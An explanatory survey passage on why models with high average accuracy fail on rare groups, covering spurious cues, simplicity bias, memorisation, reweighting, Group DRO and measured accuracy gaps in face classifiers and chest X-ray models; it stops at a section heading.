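# Average-case performance, unrepresentative training data, and interpretability as a tool for debugging machine learning models

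## What an average score leaves out, and what it means to debug a model

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build one that recognises pneumonia, developers gather chest X-rays labelled by doctors, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers mostly match the labels. Developers then tend to judge the model by a single figure, the share of new cases it gets right. A model can score very well on this measure and still be regularly wrong, with high confidence, about one kind of case, such as patients from another hospital or, in face recognition, groups of people who rarely appeared in the training photographs.

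Interpretability methods show a person what a model's outputs depend on. Many researchers hope to use them to find such failures, work out the cause and remove it, which they call debugging, by analogy with ordinary software. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo (2022) described explanations of already trained models as the de facto debugging tools, but said it was unclear whether they worked.

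### Training, testing and the average

Training compares each of the model's answers with the correct label and measures the mismatch as a number called the loss. The loss is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the average loss over all training examples. Choosing a model this way is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Every example has the same weight in the average, so a kind of case that supplies one example in twenty has one-twentieth of the weight.

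A model could reach a low average loss by memorising its training examples, but it would be useless in practice. Developers guard against this by setting some data aside and testing the model on it after training. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that developers usually split the data at random, so both parts come from the same source and have the same make-up. The test then measures how well the model does on new examples that resemble its training data.

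Suppose a test set has 10,000 cases, 9,500 of a common kind and 500 of a rare kind. A model gets 99% of the common cases right and 60% of the rare ones. That makes 9,405 plus 300 correct answers, or 97.05% overall. Of the 295 errors, 200 fall on the rare cases, which make up 5% of the test set. If the task is a yes-or-no question with both answers equally common, 60% is not much better than tossing a coin. A second model that gets every common case right and guesses at random on the rare ones would score about 97.5%, so anyone choosing by overall accuracy would pick it.

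Real models show gaps of this size. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of water or land. Most waterbirds appeared on water and most landbirds on land; of 4,795 training images, only 56 had a waterbird on land. A standard image model with ordinary training reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. It classified every training image correctly, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

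In this literature, a group is a set of examples that share a property, such as patients from one hospital or waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the share of correct predictions in the group where the model does worst, which is 60% in the invented example. Average group accuracy is the mean of the groups' accuracies, with each group counted equally, which is 79.5% in the same example. Both measures require someone to have identified the right groups and recorded which group each example belongs to, which often hasn't been done.

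### Cues, shortcuts and shifts

A model can be weak on a group simply because the group is rare in the training data. Another cause, discussed more often, is a spurious cue, which is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but has no stable connection to it. A decision rule that relies on such a cue is called a shortcut. For example, cows in photographs usually stand on grass, so a model can do well at recognising cows by recognising grass, but it then fails on a cow at the beach.

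In a toy problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use their position and ignore their shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and testing on pictures that share all these patterns can't reveal which rule a network has learned.

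Researchers often call this the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A commission of experts apparently confirmed the ability. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, because the horse had been reacting to the questioner's posture. The effect is also called shortcut learning, simplicity bias and group robustness, among other names. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers who use one name seldom cite work under the others.

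A shortcut causes harm when the data change. Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. The mildest-looking form is a change in the proportions of different groups, which *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls subpopulation shift. If the first model above, with its 99% and 60% accuracy, is used in a clinic where the rare kind makes up half the patients, its overall accuracy drops from 97.05% to 79.5% although the model has not changed. Choosing the model with the best average does not protect against this. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, whose group tested models in new settings, says in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026) that the best model on average could be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent of the new data.

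### Three ways a sample can be unrepresentative

People often blame such failures on "biased data", a phrase that covers at least three different defects.

The simplest reason a model does worse on a group is that the group is missing or rare in the training data. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give the example of ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs widely used to train image models. About 45% of the pictures come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India, and a model trained on them recognises a category such as "bridegroom" less well in pictures from Pakistan or India than in pictures from North America or Western Europe. Suresh and Guttag add that if a group makes up 5% of the population, even a sample that matches the population's proportions will contain few examples of it,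 and the model will probably be less reliable for that group.

A sample can also contain plenty of every kind of case and still mislead, because its features are correlated differently than they will be in use. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that estimates children's ages from X-rays of the hand. Radiologists place a small lead "L" beside the hand to mark the left side. The dataset's makers had scaled all the hands to a similar size, so the letter looks bigger next to a younger child's hand, and the model was using the letter's relative size to estimate age. More data prepared the same way would have contained the same pattern. Geirhos and colleagues likewise observe that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

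In other datasets, the labels record something other than what the developers want to predict. For example, developers use arrests in police data as a stand-in for crimes, but where police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, differences in arrests don't match differences in crime. This defect is the hardest to notice from test scores because the test labels normally come from the same process as the training labels, so a model can look accurate in every group while predicting the wrong thing.

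Suresh and Guttag show why the distinction matters with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, collects more pictures of women, and sees the gap shrink. The other has a model that rates job candidates from past human ratings and seldom rates women as suitable. This engineer also collects more data on women, but nothing improves because the new ratings come from the same kind of human judgement as the old ones. A real dataset can have several defects at once. Yang and colleagues find three of their four basic types of shift in Waterbirds: a spurious cue, an imbalance between backgrounds and an imbalance between the two labels.

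### Debugging in five steps

Adebayo defines a model bug as any output that differs from the true answer by more than a tolerance the user sets. If a buyer accepts an error of $10,000 on a $100,000 house, a prediction of $95,000 is fine and one of $50,000 is a bug. The definition does not specify the cause, and finding the cause is most of the work of debugging. Authors divide debugging slightly differently, but five steps cover it: detect that something is wrong, locate the cases it affects, diagnose the cause, correct it, and verify that the correction worked.

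*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) describes how models that detect skin cancer come to treat a band-aid as a sign that a lesion is benign, because band-aids appear mostly next to harmless lesions in the training photographs. Detecting this fault means noticing that the model misses some cancers it should catch, or that it reacts to something irrelevant. Locating it means establishing that the affected pictures are those with band-aids. If no one has labelled the band-aids in advance, developers have to search for a slice, a coherent subset of the data on which the model fails unusually often.

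Diagnosis then has to distinguish between causes that would produce the same errors. The model may rely on the band-aid, or pictures with band-aids may be rare or come from a clinic whose labels are poor. The choice of remedy depends on which explanation is right. In a survey of 31 practitioners in *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024), the action people proposed depended heavily on the cause they suspected. Suspected causes included unfinished training, a spurious cue and an imbalanced dataset, and the proposed remedies ranged from relabelling to collecting more data to changing the model's design.

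Correction can change the data, the training objective or the finished model. Checking that a correction worked is hard. Delzer and Bender point out that the data set aside for checking usually contain the same spurious cue as the training data, so a model that still uses the shortcut will score well on them. In *Reveal to Revise*, Pahde and colleagues addressed this by cutting band-aids out of some pictures and pasting them into others. After they penalised one network for attending to band-aids, its accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.4% on the altered pictures but fell from 80.1% to 78.0% on the originals. Someone who tested it only on the originals would have concluded that the correction had made the model worse.

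Ordinary software is easier to debug because a programmer can usually trace a wrong result to a line of code, edit the line and run the program again. A model that relies on band-aids may have no faulty line. The training code lowered the average loss, as intended, and the harmful rule is spread over many parameters, none of which stands for "band-aid, therefore benign". The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) notes that bugs can be in the data, the training program or the software libraries it uses, so a developer may have to search all of them. Developers also often lack an independent source of correct answers to test against, a difficulty that the literature review *Software engineering for artificial intelligence and machine learning software* (2020) lists alongside the much larger range of possible inputs.

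Repairs to a model can also be temporary. If developers adjust the finished model but leave the data alone, the shortcut may come back the next time they train on those data. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) argues for cleaning the dataset itself for this reason. AI systems are now beginning to take over some of the debugging work. *DeepFix* (2026) presents agents that collect test findings, propose root causes and give the developer a ranked list of next steps.

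### The main families of interpretability method

Some models are readable by design, such as a short list of rules that a person can follow from input to output. The other families of interpretability methods examine models that are otherwise opaque.

- An attribution map gives each part of an input, such as each pixel, a score for how much it contributed to the prediction.
- A concept vector is a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, that corresponds to a property people can name, such as the presence of a band-aid.
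- A counterfactual explanation is a minimally changed version of an input that flips the model's decision.
- Training data attribution estimates which training examples are responsible for a given prediction or behaviour.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which people can interpret.

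### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Most of the well-known successes of these methods are single cases in which somebody looked at an explanation and spotted a fault. These cases show that explanations can reveal faults, but not how often they do. Researchers have little reason to write up inspections in which they found nothing, and a fault that an explanation failed to reveal may never be discovered. Other kinds of study address some of these problems but have limitations of their own.

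| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Under what conditions does a low average loss go with high error in some group? | How often real data meet those conditions |
| Measurement across groups, hospitals and data sources | How large are the gaps in actual models? | What causes them |
| Case reports | Can a method expose a fault that nobody suspected? | How often it misses faults or raises false alarms |
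| Experiments with planted faults | Does a method reveal a defect that the experimenters know is there? | Whether natural faults are equally visible |
| Studies of users | Do people find more errors with explanations than without? | Whether specialists working on their own models would do the same |
| Experiments that trace behaviour to training data | Which examples produce a behaviour, and does it change when researchers remove or alter them? | How far the answer carries over to other models and datasets |
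| Comparisons of repairs | Which correction helps the worst group most, and at what cost elsewhere? | Whether anyone would have found the fault in the first place |

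## Theory: why minimising average loss leaves some predictions wrong

The average loss over a dataset equals the sum of its groups' losses, each multiplied by the group's share of the data. With m groups, shares p(g) and losses L(g):

average loss = p(1) × L(1) + p(2) × L(2) + … + p(m) × L(m)

If a group makes up 2% of the data, a model that went from getting every case in it right to getting every case wrong would lose two percentage points of overall accuracy. The other 98% of the data counts 49 times as much towards the overall average loss, so a change to the model that lowers the average loss there by 0.01 lowers the overall average even if it raises the small group's average loss by 0.48.

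A small group's low weight in the average loss does not by itself cause errors in that group. If a single model were the best possible for every group, it would also have the lowest average loss, whatever each group's share of the data. Theorists have found several further causes of such errors.

### A shortcut can be the best rule for the training data

Suppose a model sees two cues in a yes-or-no task where both answers are equally common. The spurious cue matches the label in 98% of the training data and the genuine cue in 95%. The cues are independent given the label, so one is no more likely to be wrong when the other is. Each cue can be right or wrong, so there are four kinds of case.

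| Spurious cue | Genuine cue | Share of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 93.1% |
| Right | Wrong | 4.9% |
| Wrong | Right | 1.9% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.1% |

Statisticians measure the strength of such evidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. The spurious cue has log-odds of ln(0.98/0.02) = 3.89 and the genuine cue ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. When the cues agree, their log-odds add up and the answer is almost certain. When they disagree, the cue with the larger log-odds is more likely to be right. In the table, the cues disagree in 6.8% of cases, and the spurious cue is right in 72% of those. The best rule for these data therefore always gives the spurious cue's answer, and the genuine cue affects only how confident the model is.

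This rule scores 98% on average and 0% on the 2% of cases where the cue is wrong. A rule based on the genuine cue alone scores 95% in both groups, but ordinary training would not produce it, because its average loss under the standard logarithmic loss is 0.199, compared with 0.048 for the best rule using both cues.

Now suppose the spurious cue becomes uninformative after deployment, matching the label only half the time. The model's accuracy drops to 50%, while relying on the genuine cue alone would still give 95%. The model's confidence doesn't reveal these errors, because in the half of cases where the cues disagree, it still assigns 72% probability to the spurious cue's answer, which is right only 5% of the time.

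*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "structural failure" for cases where a model with the desired behaviour cannot also have the best score on the training distribution. It cites a skin-lesion model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. A doctor may have drawn the mark using information that the photograph lacks, so the most accurate predictor on that distribution has to use the ink. In use, the model would see lesions before any doctor had marked them.

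*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) precisely defines a spurious cue as one that, in training, adds information about the label beyond what the core feature supplies, but adds none in deployment. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, for a class of regression models, there is a trade-off between reliance on a spurious cue and test loss. Relying on the cue can therefore improve performance as long as the data stay the same.

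### Why networks learn the easier cue first

If the genuine cue were always right, the best rule would use it and gain nothing from the spurious cue. Neural networks often follow the spurious cue anyway. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of the standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), to find simple rules. SGD repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and slightly adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch.

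Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined one feature as simpler than another if a boundary with fewer straight pieces can separate the classes. In their artificial data, a single cut along one feature separated the positive examples from the negative ones. Along each of the other features, the two classes alternated in five bands. Any one feature was enough to predict the label perfectly.

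The researchers tested which features the trained networks used by shuffling a feature's values among the examples, which broke its connection with the label. The networks' performance fell to chance when the simple feature was shuffled, but did not change when all the complex ones were, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could still learn the complex features, and did so perfectly when the researchers removed the simple one.

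A second experiment used pictures with a handwritten digit stacked above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. In a third experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the complex features predicted it perfectly. The networks still used the simple feature and reached only about 95% accuracy on test data, even after a search over training settings, so in this case the bias towards simple features lowered average performance too.

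Shah and colleagues also proved a version of the effect for a network with one hidden layer and a particular artificial dataset. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gave a more general definition and proof for such networks. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) tracked, unlike either earlier proof, each step of training on data with both a spurious cue and a genuine cue that is harder to learn, for a two-layer network trained by ordinary SGD.

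Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends only on whether the first two numbers differ, a relation called exclusive-or (XOR), and neither number alone predicts it. The third number is a spurious cue that matches the label in all but a small share λ of cases. The remaining numbers are noise.

1. In a very short opening phase, the network's two layers come into line on the spurious cue, so that later updates reinforce it.
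2. The network's weights on both the cue and the XOR pattern then grow in proportion to their size, but the cue has a far larger head start, by a factor of about √d. Soon the network's answers simply copy the cue.
3. The network is now right and confident about nearly all examples, so these contribute almost nothing to further updates. The exceptions have a high loss but a tiny weight. Growth of the XOR pattern slows exponentially as the weight on the cue increases.

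As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions, after training that would have been enough to learn XOR without the cue.

The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the inputs get longer. When the share is fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations and simplified calculation suggest a better outcome. In runs with 100 inputs and enough exceptions, some neurons learned the XOR pattern after about 500 steps and the network came to classify both groups correctly, although other neurons kept the spurious cue. The difference matters for repairs that retrain only a network's last layer, which depend on the earlier layers having learned the genuine cue.

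How strong must a cue be to win? For a linear model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives the condition

strength of spurious cue × (2α − 1) > strength of genuine cue

where α is the share of examples in which the spurious cue matches the label, and "strength" is the size of the signal in the input. At α = 0.98 a spurious cue wins if it is about 4% stronger than the genuine one. At α = 0.75 it has to be twice as strong. Simplicity can also hurt a group without any such cue. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports wider gaps between groups even in balanced data, when the model finds one group more complex than another.

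These results are hard to apply to a particular network because they assume a list of the available cues with a known complexity for each, and nobody has such a list for chest X-rays. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that real spurious cues are usually the simple ones. This is plausible for a hospital tag or a patch of grass, but their theorem does not prove it.

### How large models fit the exceptions without learning from them

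Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have enough parameters to fit every training example, including the exceptions. The Waterbirds network did fit every training example, but it still performed poorly on new images from its worst group.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested how a model's size affects its errors on rare groups. One of their tasks was to recognise blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men are rare. They gave the rare groups extra weight in training so that every group counted equally. The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the group it did worst on in training and 25.6% at test time. The largest networks made no training errors, but their worst-group test error exceeded 60%, even though average error fell as the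 networks grew. Without the extra weights, networks of every size did badly on their worst group.

Suppose the training set in the example above has 10,000 examples. A large model that relies on the spurious cue has to memorise the 200 examples where that cue misleads, while one that relies on the genuine cue has to memorise 500. Memorising an example means fitting it through its accidental details, such as noise in the pixels, which increases the overall size of the model's weights. Among the solutions that fit the data perfectly, training tends towards the one with the smallest weights, so the model ends up relying on the spurious cue and memorising the 200 exceptions.

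The researchers proved this for a linear model with one genuine feature, one spurious feature and N noise features. If the model relies on the spurious feature, the squared size of its weights need only grow with the number of exceptions, whereas if it relies on the genuine feature, the squared size grows with the size of the whole dataset. Once N is large enough, the error in the worst group is at least two-thirds. A model without noise features cannot memorise, and in a comparable setting its worst-group error stays below a quarter when the groups have equal weight.

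The theorem's conditions are extreme: at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, there are at least 100 exceptions, and the spurious feature is much cleaner than the genuine one. Simulations with 3,000 examples, a tenth of them exceptions, showed the same pattern in a milder setting. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, compared with about 55% for very large models. Larger size is harmful only with certain data. When the researchers made the groups equal in size, large models did better than small ones on the worst group too.

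The counting argument also cannot explain why a network learns a shortcut when the genuine cue is always right, because using that cue would leave nothing to memorise and the count would favour it. In that case, simplicity bias has to explain why the network starts with the shortcut, and memorisation explains how it can then remove its training errors while still relying on the shortcut.

### Small groups and the long tail

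Even without a misleading cue, a model learns less reliably from few examples. A rate estimated from the 56 training pictures of waterbirds on land has a standard error of up to 6.7 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for one estimated from all 4,795 pictures. Similarly, in a Waterbirds model that Sagawa and colleagues trained to do well on its worst group, accuracy fell by 15.4 points between training and test data for the smallest group and by 1.0 for the largest. For the same reason, the guarantee on worst-group loss in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) depends on the size of the smallest group.

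Many rare cases do not form a group that anyone would name. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of many kinds. The class of birds, for example, includes different species photographed from different angles. A few kinds are common, and the rest form a long tail of rare ones. Some kinds will appear only once in the training sample, and some will not appear at all. Feldman asks what a model loses if it fails to fit the examples whose kind appears only once.

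Each such failure raises the model's expected error by the expected frequency of a kind that appeared exactly once in the sample. Suppose there are 50,000 kinds, the i-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and the sample has n = 50,000 examples. About 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and each of these that the model doesn't fit adds at least 0.47/n to its expected error. A model that fits none of them has an expected error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable, which is about 15% when there are ten equally common classes.

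A single training example may come from a moderately rare group, which is worth learning, or be an outlier that will never recur. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two, so a learning algorithm has to memorise both to avoid missing the rare groups. Feldman counts a label as memorised if the model is much more likely to predict it correctly when trained with that example than when trained without it. Limiting memorisation, for example by compressing a model or protecting the privacy of its training data, can therefore reduce accuracy more for rare groups than for common ones.

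This seems to contradict the finding that memorised exceptions are useless, but the two models differ in whether memorising one example helps with similar ones. Feldman assumes that fitting one example of a kind also improves predictions for the rest of that kind, a condition he calls coupling. The linear model of Sagawa and colleagues memorises each example through noise that no other example shares, so the benefit doesn't extend to similar cases. A real network is closer to Feldman's model if it fits a rare picture by what the picture shows rather than by incidental details. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) considers it unclear how far the theoretical need for memorisation extends to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) lends some support to the view that memorisation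 helps, arguing that a model can combine memorised rare examples to handle new cases.

### Models that tie on the test set

Suppose next that both cues always match the label, as position and shape did in the pictures of stars and moons. You then cannot tell from test scores which cue a model uses. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good test scores. If those models behave differently on other data, the procedure has no way to pick the right one.

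A structural failure should recur whenever developers repeat the training, because the data favour the wrong rule, whereas an underspecified procedure gives varying results. D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the starting parameters and other chance elements of training. They ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that the ordinary test set doesn't cover, for example by scoring subgroups separately, changing the camera, or altering one detail of an input to see whether the answer changes. In image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, models with nearly the same test scores performed differently on the stress tests.

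Retraining a model with several seeds is therefore a simple way to investigate the cause of a fault. If every copy fails in the same way, the fault probably comes from the data or the training method. If only some copies fail, the developers may already have a better one, but they need a test that can identify it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest stress test that can decide between two candidates that fit the data equally well. Differences between seeds also raise the amount of evidence needed to call one medical-imaging model better than another, according to *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025).

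Stress tests examine only a model's behaviour. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models can behave identically while relying on very different internal mechanisms. This is one theoretical reason to examine a model's internals as well as its scores.

### Reweighting a biased sample

If developers know how the training sample differs from the cases the model will meet, they can correct the average. Let p(g) be a group's share of the training data and q(g) its share in use. The average loss in use is the sum of q(g) × L(g), and this equals

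sum over groups of p(g) × [q(g)/p(g)] × L(g)

So it is enough to multiply each training example's loss by q(g)/p(g), a method called importance weighting. To make all groups count equally, developers weight each example by 1/p(g).

In the example with two cues, suppose the developers expect the spurious cue to be right half the time. Cases where it is wrong get a weight of 0.5/0.02 = 25, and the others get 0.5/0.98 = 0.51. In the weighted data the spurious cue has log-odds of zero, so the best rule uses only the genuine cue. But in a sample of 10,000, the 200 cases where the spurious cue is wrong carry half of the total weight. The genuine cue is also wrong in about ten of these, and each of the ten counts as much as 49 cases where the spurious cue is right.

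If a group is absent from the training data, p(g) is zero and the formula breaks down. No weight would help, because there are no examples to apply it to. Statisticians use the term positivity for the requirement that every relevant kind of case can occur in the data, and D'Amour and colleagues trace failures from underspecification to violations of this requirement. If the data contain no waterbirds on land, they are not enough to distinguish a rule about birds from a rule about backgrounds. Solving the problem requires collecting or constructing new cases, or bringing in outside knowledge.

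Reweighting can also fail when the examples do exist. An overparameterised model can bring the loss on every example so close to zero that multiplying it by 25 makes little difference. Sagawa and colleagues show that, in the linear setting, a large model reaches the same solution with or without weights. Discarding most of the majority works better because it changes how many examples the model must memorise. If the developers keep only 200 of the 9,800 cases where the spurious cue is right, following that cue still requires memorising 200 examples, but following the genuine cue requires only about 20. On CelebA, a large network trained on a balanced subset of this kind, containing 3.4% of the data, had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with weights.

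### Training for the worst group

Importance weighting requires a guess about the shares in use. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) avoids this by preparing for the least favourable mixture of the known groups. In place of the average loss, it minimises the loss of whichever group is worst:

choose the parameters θ that minimise the maximum over g of L(θ, g)

The loss of a mixture is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it can't exceed the loss of the worst group. In the two-cue example, with cases grouped by whether the spurious cue is right, the solution uses only the genuine cue. It scores 95% in both groups, so average accuracy falls from 98% to 95%. Some drop is unavoidable here because the shortcut was the better rule on average.

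Sagawa and colleagues introduced a practical algorithm in the paper that also presented Waterbirds. It keeps a weight for each group, with the weights adding up to one, and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group at random and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss on the example and multiply the group's weight by exp(step size × loss).
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to one.
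4. Change the model's parameters to lower the loss on the example, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Suppose there are two groups, each with a weight of 0.5, and the step size is 0.1. An example from the first group has a loss of 2, so that group's weight becomes 0.5 × e^0.2 = 0.61, or 0.55 after both weights are divided by their sum. Over many steps, groups with high losses gain weight, and the model changes more in response to their examples. An earlier method picked the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings.

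Group DRO achieved little on large networks with standard settings. A network that fits every training example has almost no training loss in any group, so it already satisfies the worst-group objective. Group DRO began to work once the researchers used strong regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data perfectly. One kind is a penalty on large parameters, which they raised from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. Another is early stopping, which ends training after a few passes through the data. In the third dataset, MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a spurious cue for contradiction.

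| Dataset and regularisation | Ordinary training: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 97.3% / 60.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty | 95.7% / 21.3% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| CelebA, standard | 94.8% / 41.1% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
| CelebA, strong penalty | 95.8% / 37.8% | 93.5% / 86.7% |
| MultiNLI, standard | 82.5% / 65.7% | 82.0% / 66.4% |
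| MultiNLI, early stopping | 82.8% / 66.0% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Regularisation on its own greatly reduced accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds. A network that can't fit every example must get some wrong, and under ordinary training those are the rare ones, much as we would expect from Feldman's argument. Group DRO changes which errors the network makes.

Sagawa and colleagues also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant they tuned, because performance drops more from training to test in small groups. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they tuned both methods fully, Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than the other method's across the three datasets. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) derives guarantees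 for a less severe objective, which considers only mixtures of groups within a set distance of a reference mixture.

The theory of Group DRO is strongest for convex problems, where the loss surface is a single bowl. For these problems, the expected gap between the algorithm's worst-group loss and the best achievable one shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps. Training with some fixed set of importance weights would also lead to the same solution. Neither result carries over to deep networks, because their loss surfaces are not convex. Sagawa and colleagues construct a non-convex example with two data points in which Group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every choice of importance weights leads to 1.0.

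Newer work extends the guarantees under different assumptions. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization over Decentralized Networks*, use methods from convex optimisation to prove a rate of √(log m / T) for m groups when the data sit on separate machines. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) drops convexity but requires another condition on the shape of the objective. These theorems cover only how well the algorithm minimises its objective. Developers still have to test whether a particular network has learned the genuine cue and whether it will do well on new members of its worst group.

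Group DRO also protects only the groups in its objective. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, prove that however a population is divided into two or more groups, omitting at least one of them has one of two results. Either ordinary training already solves the worst-group problem for the remaining groups, or some solution to that problem does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. The proof doesn't identify the group or imply that every omitted group does worse. Group DRO needs samples from every group, as Delzer and Bender note, so it also can't protect a group that developers know about but have no examples of.

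## Measurement: how accuracy differs between groups, hospitals and data sources

Theory explains how a model with a low average loss can fail on a whole group of cases, but not how large these gaps are in the systems people build and sell. Researchers measure the gaps by running finished models on different kinds of cases and comparing the results.

### Faces and chest X-rays

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classified people in photographs as male or female. In two common test collections, about 80% and 86% of the faces were lighter-skinned, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled their own collection from portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They divided the portraits by gender and skin type and calculated the error rate for each group. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated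 the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019), after the companies released new versions.

| Program | Accuracy on all faces, first test | Errors on lighter-skinned men, first test | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors on darker-skinned women, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

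IBM's first program classified 88% of all the faces correctly but misclassified more than a third of the darker-skinned women. The companies' later improvement suggests that they could fix much of the problem once somebody had measured it. But in the second study, programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women. Both tests used the same portraits, so the gains may be smaller on other pictures. Error rates also cannot establish whether the cause was a shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data or something else.

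In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018), John Zech and colleagues trained and tested models on 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. In three of five comparisons, models did significantly worse on X-rays from an outside hospital than on new X-rays from the hospitals they had trained on.

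A model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH ones, so knowing an image's source helped a lot in predicting pneumonia. The researchers calculated that ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate would reach an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. They also showed that networks could identify the hospital system from the image more than 99.9% of the time. The pneumonia model could therefore have improved its predictions on the combined data by using the hospital as a cue, though these results don't prove that it did.

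A follow-up by Marcus Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), gave stronger evidence. Their model detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They then built a test set that matched patients with and without fractures on recorded characteristics such as age and on hospital details such as the scanner used. The AUC on this set was 0.52, barely better than guessing.

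### Accuracy on the line

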